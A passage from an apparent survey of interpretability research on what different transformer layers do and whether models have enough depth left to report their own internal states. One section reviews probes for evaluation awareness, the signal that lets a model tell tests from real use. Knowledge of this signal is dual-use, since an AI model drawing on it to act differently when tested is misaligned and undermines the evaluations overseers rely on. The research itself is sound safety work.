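Because "po|or" and "err|or" end in the same fragment, any difference at "or" must come from the fragment before it. Busigin and Pinter took the attention output at "or" from the successful run and patched it into the failed one, one layer at a time. Patching layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed an average of 53 percent of the gap to a successful "poor" over 6,409 such pairs, more than patching any other layer. The same patch had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Three heads produced most of the layer 1 effect. Their output pointed only weakly toward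 the vector of the whole word, so attention had brought over information about "po" but not yet the word "poor".

Other pairs shared the first fragment, such as "fo|lder", which worked, and "fo|od", which did not. Attention delivers nearly the same information in both cases, and patching its output closed only 1 percent of the gap, compared with 53 percent for the output of the layer 1 MLP. The MLP therefore joins the fragments, using what attention has delivered. When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this as evidence that the MLP does not simply look up a stored word.

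Whether an MLP can use what attention fetched in the same layer depends on the architecture. If A is what attention adds and M is the MLP, the two common designs are

sequential: h + A + M(h + A)

parallel: h + A + M(h)

GPT-2 and Llama run attention and the MLP in sequence within each layer, while Pythia runs them in parallel. In either design, the first layer's attention can use earlier tokens. The first layer's MLP receives the result in GPT-2 and Llama, but in Pythia it receives only the current token. Lad and colleagues describe the whole first layer as a function of the current token alone, which is true only of the MLP in parallel models. Even so, patching the first layer of Llama 2 7B had no effect on the split words, so that model apparently makes little use of earlier tokens there.

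### How many layers joining takes

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers used for detokenization varied with how a model represents word order. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each absolute position in the text. Many newer ones use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that their score depends on the distance between tokens. Detokenization took one to five layers in models with rotary encoding and five to ten in models with learned absolute positions. BLOOM, which uses another distance-based method, fell in between.

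Size, tokenizer and training data did not explain the difference. GPT-J 6B and GPT-Neo 1.3B share a tokenizer and training set, but two-token words were mostly complete after layer 1 in GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, and only after layer 5 in GPT-Neo, which doesn't. Busigin and Pinter suspect, but have not tested, that an attention head with access to the distances between tokens can pick out the previous token in one step, while the other models first have to work out the distance from two absolute positions.

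The GPT-2 results are consistent only if attending to the right fragment is not enough. Kamoda and colleagues found suitable attention already in the first layer of the smallest version. In the two largest versions, however, patching the entire vector after layer 1 closed only about 2 percent of the gap, and patching did not close 80 percent until layer 7.

Words with more tokens need more layers. In Llama 2 7B, two-token words reached the 80 percent mark at layer 2 and six-token words at layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the model. The middle tokens pass information along, each about one layer later than the token before it. In GPT-2 XL, four-token words took until layer 17 of 48. A state that depends on a rare name can therefore start to form much later than one that depends on a common word, with fewer layers remaining after it.

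A simple probe on the vectors at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B could already detect whether the joining had worked. It separated successful from failed splits with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. However, Busigin and Pinter compared only the best and worst fifths of the splits, which makes the task easier. They also studied only words that exist as single tokens, because other words have no whole-word vector for comparison. This excluded words such as rare names and technical terms, for which detokenization probably matters most.

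### Features that do not yet predict a word

A vector for "bank" still doesn't specify which kind of bank the text is about. Working out such things from context is the main task of the second proposed stage, feature engineering. Lad and colleagues illustrate it with Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For "the river bank" and "the robbed bank", the correct answer is no. They trained a linear probe at each layer to answer from the model's vectors at the target word. In all the model families, the probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell.

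The logit lens predictions change later. They have high entropy through the early and middle layers, and their KL divergence from the model's final prediction stays high until around the midpoint, where it starts to fall. (One sentence in the paper calls this divergence low in the early layers, but the graphs show the opposite.) So the probe can tell the two meanings of "bank" apart at a depth where the logit lens shows little progress toward the next word.

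Both curves need careful interpretation. High entropy in the middle may partly reflect a format mismatch, because training fits the word-scoring matrix only to the last layer's vectors, as Lu, Wang and Huang note in *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026). The later drop in probe accuracy shows only that the meaning is harder for a linear classifier to extract. The model may have lost the meaning or converted it into a form useful for predicting the next word.

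Lu and colleagues also show that a model can fail to use such a feature. In "John promised Mary to leave", the person leaving is John, although Mary is the nearer name. On sentences like this, Qwen3-0.6B chose the right person only 25 percent of the time, while a probe on its vectors was right 90 percent of the time. The gap remained in the much larger 14B model, which scored 58 percent in one format, against 100 percent for the probe. The test has only 48 sentences, and the probe scores are somewhat too high because they are the best over all layers.

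### When has a state formed?

The layer-budget argument depends on the layer at which a state has formed, but researchers define that layer in at least three ways:

- *First detection.* The first layer where a probe does better than chance.
- *Peak accuracy.* The layer where a probe does best.
- *First effect.* The first layer where patching the state changes the output.

A probe may detect a concept at an earlier layer than the one where the model represents it, because the probe can rely on surface features of the text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to sort texts into ten emotion categories, so chance was 10 percent. The best probe, at layer 11, reached 63.6 percent on new texts, but a classifier that only counted words, without any language model, reached 54.6 percent. A probe on the lowest layers could therefore score well above chance from vocabulary alone. *Mechanistic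 Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some emotion-related probes did very well in early layers but failed when applied to later ones, and suggests that they had picked up superficial cues such as sentence length.

The location of peak accuracy is often imprecise. In *From Encoding to Generation*, layers 8 to 17 were about equally good, so layer 11's first place matters little. The peak also doesn't show whether the model uses the information there. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied how Llama 3 8B separates numbers by digit count. The separation was clearest in the middle and later layers, but changing it at layer 16 barely affected the model's answers, while changing it at layer 5 had a large effect.

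The first layer where patching has an effect is closest to the measure needed for the argument, but it depends on which token the experimenter patches, because a state may exist at an earlier token while the last token has no trace of it. Successful patching at the last layer is also uninformative, since a vector copied from there already contains the finished answer.

The emotion profile in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. It covers Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes text, sound and images and has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The paper uses probes, the logit lens and steering, which adds a vector for an emotion and measures how much more strongly the model's text expresses it.

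| What happens | Layer | Layers above it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering has its largest effect | 19 or 20 | 8 or 7 |
| The probe reaches 95 percent of its best accuracy | 20 | 7 |
| The logit lens ranks the emotion word in the top 50 | 23 | 4 |
| The probe is most accurate | 27 | 0 |

The remaining depth for emotion in this model is therefore seven or eight layers by the first measure and zero by the last. Adding a vector for joy at layer 27 had no more effect than adding a random vector.

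Wang and colleagues propose that steering works best where a state is already readable and enough layers remain to act on it. As a formula, the effect at layer l is proportional to

max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

where probe(l) is the probe's accuracy, L is the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds for readability and remaining layers. This is close to the layer-budget argument, applied to steering. With thresholds fitted separately to each model, the formula hit the best layer exactly in Qwen and missed by one layer in Phi-4-Multimodal. In MiniCPM-o, it missed by nine. There, the probe was most accurate at layer 10, but steering worked best at layer 19. Two adjustable numbers per model make the successes less impressive, and the failure suggests that a state can be readable, with plenty of layers above it, and still not be in a form that those layers can use.

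### Emotion, confidence and evaluation awareness

Most studies of emotion measure the emotion described in a text, which is not necessarily a state of the model's own. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, gave ten models short descriptions of events, such as baking a delicious cobbler, and had them name the writer's emotion as the next word. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, linear probes at the last token stopped improving at about layer 10, or 62 percent of the way up. Patching that token's vector agreed with the probes, having no effect in the early layers and transferring the emotion reliably from about layer 10. This is probably because attention in layers 9 to 11 gathers the emotional information from the description, so the last token has little to transfer before then. In the early layers, a probe with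 one hidden layer read the emotion considerably better than the linear probes did, so some of the information was already there in a form that linear probes miss.

Other models differ moderately. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested probes at five depths and found the best accuracy at 50 percent depth in Llama 3.2 3B and 75 percent depth in Qwen3-4B. But the probes already exceeded 60 percent accuracy at 25 percent depth.

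Confidence is a better example of a state that users ask about. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3 27B, whose last layer is number 61, rate its confidence in its answers to trivia questions without first reasoning in writing. Steering the model with vectors for high and low confidence at the line break right after the answer changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25, or 34 to 41 percent of the way up. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, or 49 to 57 percent. They also replaced the model's activation vector at the line break with one from a different question. If the model had been unsure about that other question, its rating fell, and this effect was largest at layer 26. Even layer 35 has more than 25 layers after it, so this model seems to have enough layers left to report its confidence.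 Probes could also read confidence at the token after the line break, where neither steering nor replacing the vector had any effect.

Profiles of evaluation awareness, the information in a model that distinguishes tests from real use, are much less consistent. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) probed eleven models for this information and asked them directly whether a text came from a test or from deployment. The table is ordered by the depth at which the probe did best. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 50 percent.

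| Model | Depth of probe peak | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3% | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30% | 0.59 | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33% | 0.71 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 0.87 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 0.69 | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 0.69 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 0.76 | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96% | 0.79 | 49% |
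| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 0.79 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0.66 | 61% |

In the two largest Qwen models, the peak at 2 or 3 percent of depth is in the first or second layer, where the vectors have had hardly any processing and the probe is probably detecting little more than which words the prompt contains. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, and so make it accessible earlier, but this seems unlikely for these two models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a peak at layer 2 in Qwen 2.5 32B, and suggests that the model may have seen test data in training. Manek checked for memorized test questions and found no sign of them.

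Some of the variation may be noise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers several of the same models on part of the same benchmark. It agrees with Manek on where the peak falls for the instruction-tuned versions of both Llama models and Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 9B, however, it puts the peak at layer 4 of 41, about 10 percent of the way up, while Manek puts it at 98 percent. In many of its models, the average AUROC over all layers was close to 0.5, so the best layer stands out from many that carry almost no linear signal.

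Among the models in Manek's table, those that form the information late do not consistently give worse answers when asked about it. Two of the models at the bottom of the table perform at chance, but Gemma 2 2B, whose probe peaks with only the last few layers to go, gave the most accurate answers of all eleven. Llama 3.2 1B was at chance despite an early peak and the strongest probe signal, though it gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the questions. These results are weak evidence against the layer-budget argument, because a usable form of the information may exist well before the probe peaks. Classifying a text is also easier than reporting on one's own state, since the model can examine the text again when it answers.

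## Late layers: turning features into the next word

By the middle layers, a model has computed much of a text's meaning, but the logit lens still shows little sign of the word it will output. Lad and colleagues describe two remaining stages. Prediction ensembling raises the scores of likely next words, and residual sharpening suppresses information that does not help the prediction. Much of the evidence for both stages comes from individual neurons in the MLPs.

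### How one neuron changes word scores

A neuron is a single unit of an MLP. Its input vector w_in determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and it adds its output vector w_out to the stream in proportion to that response. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP computes

MLP(h) = Σ σ(w_in · h) w_out

where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. The function σ passes on positive responses and reduces most negative ones to almost nothing.

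Multiplying w_out by the word-scoring matrix gives roughly how much the neuron, when active, raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) sorts neurons by the pattern of these effects. A prediction neuron raises a small set of related tokens and leaves nearly all others alone. One such neuron in GPT-2 Medium raises the tokens for the numbers 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers a small set, such as the tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

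Two statistics make it possible to find these types automatically. If z is the number for one token, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary, then

skew = average of ((z − μ) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / s)⁴

The fourth power gives extreme values heavy weight, so kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the others. The third power keeps the sign, so skew shows whether the neuron raises or lowers those few tokens. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0. A neuron that raises 500 of 50,000 tokens by equal amounts and ignores the rest has a kurtosis of about 98 and a skew of about 9.8. If it lowers them instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is −9.8. A neuron that raises half the vocabulary and lowers the other half by the same amount has a kurtosis of 1.

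Suppose a model is choosing among four words to continue "The novel first appeared in". The table gives each word's score, with the resulting probability in brackets.

| | "1970" | "1984" | "Paris" | "print" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 (53%) | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 0 (7%) |
| After a prediction neuron adds 2 to years | 4 (70%) | 3 (26%) | 1 (3%) | 0 (1%) |
| After a suppression neuron then subtracts 1 from years | 3 (64%) | 2 (24%) | 1 (9%) | 0 (3%) |

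Here, the suppression neuron makes the prediction less certain. If it had lowered "Paris" by 2 instead, "1970" would have risen from 70 to 72 percent. Suppression can therefore sharpen or soften a prediction, depending on whether it lowers weak candidates or strong ones.

Suppression neurons often seem to act on tokens that are already strong candidates. In GPT-2 Medium, neurons that lower the probability of years were active far more often when the next token really was a year. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* suggests that such a neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain. Many somewhat unreliable neurons, some raising and others lowering the probability of the same set of words, would then form the "ensemble" in prediction ensembling and give a better estimate together than any of them could alone.

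### Where these neurons are

In the sixteen models that Lad and colleagues studied, prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint. They are densest at roughly 85 percent of depth, or about layer 27 in a 32-layer model, and become rarer over the last tenth of the layers. Suppression neurons increase sharply near the end, where they outnumber prediction neurons. The older study had found the same pattern in five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights, and largely the same pattern in five Pythia models, so the pattern is unlikely to come from chance in a single training run.

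The logit lens prediction approaches the model's final prediction fastest in the layers where prediction neurons become common. This relationship is less consistent across models. The strongest Phi models have the highest density of prediction and suppression neurons, at nearly 15 percent and 25 percent per layer, and their predictions converge steeply. But GPT-2's predictions converge more steeply than Pythia's, even though GPT-2 appears to have a lower density of these neurons.

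Lad and colleagues also measured the length of the vector that each MLP adds to the stream. This length grows with depth and peaks in the final layers of all sixteen models, which they take to mean that these layers contribute more to the output. The stream itself also grows, so part of the increase may only keep pace with it.

The neuron counts are also limited because projecting w_out onto the vocabulary captures only a neuron's direct effect on the scores, and a neuron at the model's midpoint can also act through all the layers above it. The cutoff between neuron types is also partly a choice. One analysis in the GPT-2 study used a kurtosis above 10, while *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) used a threshold about 231 above the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

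That study also raises a problem with the sign of the skew. In many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, a neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is

σ(w_gate · h) × (w_in · h)

The second factor can be negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector. A neuron that looks like a prediction neuron from its skew would then lower the scores of the words it appears to promote. The study therefore also takes into account whether w_gate and w_in point in similar directions. Lad and colleagues classified neurons by skew alone, so their split between prediction and suppression neurons is less certain for Llama and Qwen than for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, which don't have such gates.

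High kurtosis remains a useful signal in newer models. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) examined neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The typical one had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo 7B. But most neurons mix several concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues split these neurons' output vectors into high-kurtosis parts and found that removing one part could weaken one concept without affecting the others. A neuron that promotes several unrelated groups of words may not have high enough kurtosis to count as a prediction neuron, so the published counts probably miss many neurons that help choose the next word.

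### Predicting "-ing" and repeating layers

To test whether neurons work as an ensemble, Lad and colleagues collected 24-token passages, half of them ending in a token with "-ing". They recorded the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons at the second-to-last token, where the model predicts the last one. They trained linear probes to predict from these activations whether "-ing" would follow.

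The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and a probe on one of them did about as well as the model. This fits the finding about years, since a neuron that is active when "-ing" is likely is a good indicator of "-ing" even if it lowers the score. Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. The comparison favours the probes, which only had to answer one yes-or-no question they were trained on, while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary. Removing the neurons would test more directly whether the model depends on them.

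In another experiment, the researchers ran some layers twice. Repeating layers 5 to 7, for example, gives the order 4-5-5-6-6-7-7-8. They repeated blocks of five layers without retraining and measured the entropy of the final prediction. Repeating layers from the second half of the stack lowered the entropy below the unaltered model's. Qwen models with repeated layers at 80 to 90 percent of depth also scored better on HellaSwag.

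Lad and colleagues consider this evidence of sharpening. It suggests that the late layers make predictions more decisive, and the better benchmark scores suggest that this is not just overconfidence. But a repeated block contains both prediction and suppression neurons, and running the prediction neurons twice could lower the entropy by itself, so the experiment can't show that suppression is responsible.

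### Neurons that set confidence

Some neurons in the last layer change how confident a model is while mostly leaving its top word the same. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* described the first of these entropy neurons, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how they work. Before a model applies the word-scoring matrix W, it rescales the final vector:

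scores = W (h − m) / s

where m is the mean of the numbers in h and s is their standard deviation. An entropy neuron adds a long vector in a direction that W almost ignores. This hardly changes any score directly, but it increases s, and every score shrinks by the same factor. If the scores 4, 3, 1 and 0 from the second row of the table shrink by half, "1970" drops from 70 to 51 percent but is still the most likely word.

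Stolfo and colleagues tested this in the smallest GPT-2 by replacing a neuron's activation with its average, once with s free to change and once with s held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the replacement had about the same effect on the model's error either way. For six entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared when s was fixed.

These neurons can limit the model's confidence in its predictions. The researchers gave the model 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy, and it became very confident during the copy. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to another 70 percent. So the neuron normally limits the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. This makes the probabilities slightly less accurate when the model is right, but prevents large errors when it is confidently wrong.

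Entropy neurons can occasionally change the answer as well. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by its own beginning, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". When they fixed 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 at their average activation, the model kept 99.5 percent of its true answers. Where it had previously given neither the true answer nor the false one, it switched to copying the false one in 2.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent when they fixed random neurons instead. The entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B lacked the unusually long output vectors that had helped identify such neurons in GPT-2.

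Other parts of the model also affect confidence. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to each layer of Phi-2 (numbered 0 to 31) on MMLU questions. Accuracy levelled off by about layer 26. Calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell. They found similar trends in three other models and concluded that several late layers correct the model's confidence after it has settled on an answer. The overconfidence around layer 28 may partly come from the logit lens's format mismatch. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions given further training, for example to follow instructions. The two differ in confidence but have largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons don't explain the difference.

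A model asked "How sure are you?" about an earlier answer can't look up the probability it gave that answer, because the last layer's work reaches later passes only through the sampled word. It has to use signals from lower layers, such as those that Kumaran and colleagues found around the middle of Gemma 3 27B. Its stated confidence can differ from the actual probability even if both are well calibrated on average.

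### States that the next word does not need

If the last layers mainly help predict the next word, a state unrelated to that word may not affect the output. Later components could subtract it from the residual stream, or leave it there but add so much else that it has little effect.

Lindsey observed such a loss in an experiment on whether Claude models can control their internal states. Lindsey asked the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in another version of the prompt told it not to think about the word. At each token of the sentence, Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the word's vector, with vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline.

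In every model, the trace of the word was above the baseline when the model was told to think about the word, and stronger than when it was told not to. The difference typically emerged in the second half of the layers and shrank toward the end. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction, but a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" had a much weaker effect or none. The trace fell to the baseline by the final layer in Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the older Claude 3 models. Lindsey compares the trace in the older models to a "motor impulse" to say the word and calls the one in Opus 4.1 "silent".

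One explanation Lindsey offers is that more capable models are more confident about the next word, and that word's representation outweighs everything else. Cosine similarity can't distinguish this from active suppression. Suppose the "aquariums" part of the stream has length 10 and is at right angles to the rest. If the whole vector has length 50, its similarity to the "aquariums" part is 0.2. If later layers add to the rest until the whole vector has length 200, the similarity falls to 0.05, even though the "aquariums" part hasn't changed.

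In either case, the result does not show that Opus 4.1 was unable to report the state. Opus 4.1 had been told to write only the sentence, so a strong trace of "aquariums" at the output could only have caused mistakes. Higher layers at later tokens can also still read the "aquariums" vector from the middle layers, so the trace's disappearance at the final layer does not make it less available for a later answer.

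*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which applied the J-lens to Claude models, similarly found that words about introspection stayed active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it counted to five, until the final "motor" layers switched to the next token. Anthropic describes the J-lens as looking for what the model "could talk about, if asked". Asking Opus 4.1 afterwards which word it had been thinking about would not show whether it can report its internal states, because "aquariums" is in the prompt and the model could copy it. A proper test needs a state that the text does not reveal, such as an injected concept.

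The late layers can still interfere at the token where the model has to answer. In the Qwen experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the "yes" signal shrank near the output even though the prompt had asked about the injection. But when someone asks a yes-or-no question about a state, "yes" is a possible next word, and prediction neurons can raise its score like any other word's, though only if earlier processing has already turned the state into a reason to say "yes". A state that forms at layer 26 of a 32-layer model has six layers above it, but its useful remaining depth may be smaller if most of their capacity goes into adjusting word scores.

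## How much new work the later layers can do

The layers above a state help a model report that state only if they can still compute something new from it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much a model's layers build on one another. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on three Qwen 3 models.

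### What changes after a skipped layer

The researchers ran the model normally, ran it again without one layer, and compared what each later layer added to the residual stream. If c is the vector that a later layer normally adds and c′ is the vector it adds after the skip, the effect of the skip on that layer is

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose layer 60 normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping layer 50 changes this vector by an amount of length 2. The effect is then 0.2. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest value over all tokens and problems, because a model might need some late layers only rarely.

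Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack had much less effect on later layers than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the model's predictions about as much. Late layers therefore contribute to the next-word prediction mostly independently of one another, which fits the idea of prediction ensembling.

Another version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect only at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then changed almost nothing, except for a few layers at the very top. Under the reach rule, layer 60 can use what layer 50 added at an earlier token, but the model hardly ever did this on these problems.

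That is a concern for self-report because people usually ask about a state after it has formed, so the answer has to draw on earlier tokens. If a state forms in the second half of the layers, there may be many layers above it that don't normally use it. The confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B is better placed because it has its largest effect in the first half.

The boundary can fall after the midpoint, though. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers barely used each other's output from previous tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens at around layer 40 of 64, and from there on everything the earlier layers had gathered seemed to matter. A state from the middle of this model could still feed into a lot of later processing.

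### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solved a problem by building each result on the previous one, harder problems should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers at later tokens. In a three-layer model with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 1.5, and it rises if the later layers become more important. The researchers computed the score for 20 questions at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 questions with each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or number of steps.

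They also replaced a single token's vector at a single layer with an uninformative average, to find how far through the layers the model still needs that token. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle layer. Numbers used in later steps of the calculation did not stay important for longer.

The architecture does not prevent later layers from doing new work. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on math problems, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The models used more of their layers for the answer when they were not also trained to predict the wording of the question. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic changed its use of layers much less. These comparisons rest on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye, but they suggest that training on general text partly explains why large models do so little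 new work in their later layers.

To test whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of processing, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 14B version, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vector from the smaller model's. Vectors produced by new processing should be hard to predict. Instead, the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 in the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 in the large one. The researchers conclude that the deeper model spreads the same work over more layers.

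If they are right, relative depth predicts what a state can still become better than the number of layers above it does. A state that forms 60 percent of the way up has 11 layers above it in the smaller model and 19 in the larger, but the 19 layers may do little more than the 11. However, the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the maps were scored on the whole vector, so a new step that changed only a small part of the vector would hardly affect the score. Extra layers also do something useful, since greater depth predicted better benchmark results across 132 models even after the researchers accounted for width.

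### How deep is effective depth?

A model's effective depth is the part of the stack that still does substantial new work. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) measures it in three ways. The first uses the angle between what a layer adds and the stream it adds to. Layers in the first half of the stack mostly weaken what is already in the stream, while later layers mostly strengthen it, and effective depth ends where weakening gives way to strengthening. The other two measures use the logit lens. One ends effective depth at the layer where the divergence from the final prediction has fallen below half its maximum, and the other at the layer where the top five words start to overlap with the final top five. The table gives the results for GSM8K as relative depths.

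| Qwen 2.5 Instruct model | Layers | Layers start to strengthen the stream | Divergence falls by half | Top five words start to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays about the same as models grow. They also found no increase in models trained to reason in long written steps, and they attribute those models' better results to longer text rather than deeper processing of each token. The ratio also did not clearly rise from HellaSwag to GSM8K to high school competition problems.

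The choice of measure matters more than any of these factors. By the first measure, the 14B model has 15 layers left after its effective depth ends, but by the last it has only two. Individual measures can also vary widely. For one 1.5B reasoning model, the divergence measure put effective depth at 7 percent on GSM8K and 89 percent on competition problems, and Hu and colleagues themselves call the logit lens measures somewhat unstable. We therefore can't determine from these numbers how many layers are available for a self-report.

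In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test and got a partly different answer. Models had to combine between two and ten relationships from a short family story. In one story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always a single token, so the model has to work it out in one pass. In most small models, the logit lens started to show the right answer at the same layer for short and long chains of relationships. In Llama 3.1 8B, two 7B Qwen models and Phi-4-Reasoning, the right answer started to appear several layers earlier for short chains.

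Patching also showed that when the chain was longer, information about a relationship generally moved to later tokens at earlier layers. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed such differences by averaging over many tokens and defining difficulty loosely. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* likewise concludes from layer removal that the use of depth depends strongly on the task, metric and model.

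The effect grew when Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, with longer chains taking more layers to resolve. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Models in which only the attention weights changed kept their language ability and coped with longer chains, but resolved short and long ones at similar depths. Curth and colleagues suggest that general language use occupies layers that a specialized model could use for harder problems. Training a general-purpose model to report on its states may lead to the same competition for layers.

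### Early guesses and late choices

If late layers only refine a prediction, one might expect them to have little say in what the model answers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, show that refinement can include overturning the leading candidate. They used the tuned lens, which improves on the logit lens by learning a correction for each layer:

scores = W · norm(A h + b)

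The matrix A and the vector b convert the layer's vector h into the format that the word-scoring matrix W takes as input. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top words at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, about 80 percent of these early top words had changed.

Gupta and colleagues describe the early candidates as guesses by the model, but they may partly be a product of the lens. The lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so when a vector contains little information about the next word, the lens does best by choosing a common one. The researchers reduced the training signal for the most frequent token by a factor of 1,000 and still found it ranked first in early layers. This rules out a simple bias toward that token, but the lens could still be defaulting to common words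 when the vector contains little information.

The layer at which the model's final word first became its top prediction depended on the word. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, this happened at around layer 5 for words such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For facts whose answer has three tokens, the first token took until about layer 27 in Pythia, the second until layer 20 and the third until layer 12. A shortage of layers would therefore do the most harm to the first token of an answer, which is the only token that Zou and colleagues scored in their test of self-report.

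The model answered multiple-choice questions in two phases. In the first half of the layers, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking, and in the second half the model settled on one of them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by patching a vector from a run in which Pythia classified a review as "positive" or "negative" into a run on a multiple-choice exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

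This is compatible with the results of Csordás and colleagues, because choosing between two candidates at the current token doesn't have to produce anything that later tokens use. It also helps with yes-or-no questions about a state, because "yes" and "no" can be the leading candidates by the middle layers, and evidence that arrives in later layers can still determine which one the model outputs.

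Late layers can also displace a correct answer. On the longest family stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first in up to 50 percent of cases at a middle layer, but in only 10 percent at the last layer. There, the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the model's training had prepared it for a different prompt format.

### A question in two hops

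Questions that require two facts in sequence offer a direct test of whether models run out of layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The text never mentions John Lennon, the bridge entity that connects the two facts. To answer in a single pass, a model would have to go through these steps:

1. At the token "Imagine", it retrieves the performer, John Lennon.
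2. Attention carries this information to the last token, "is".
3. At the last token, it retrieves John Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono, and raises the score of her name.

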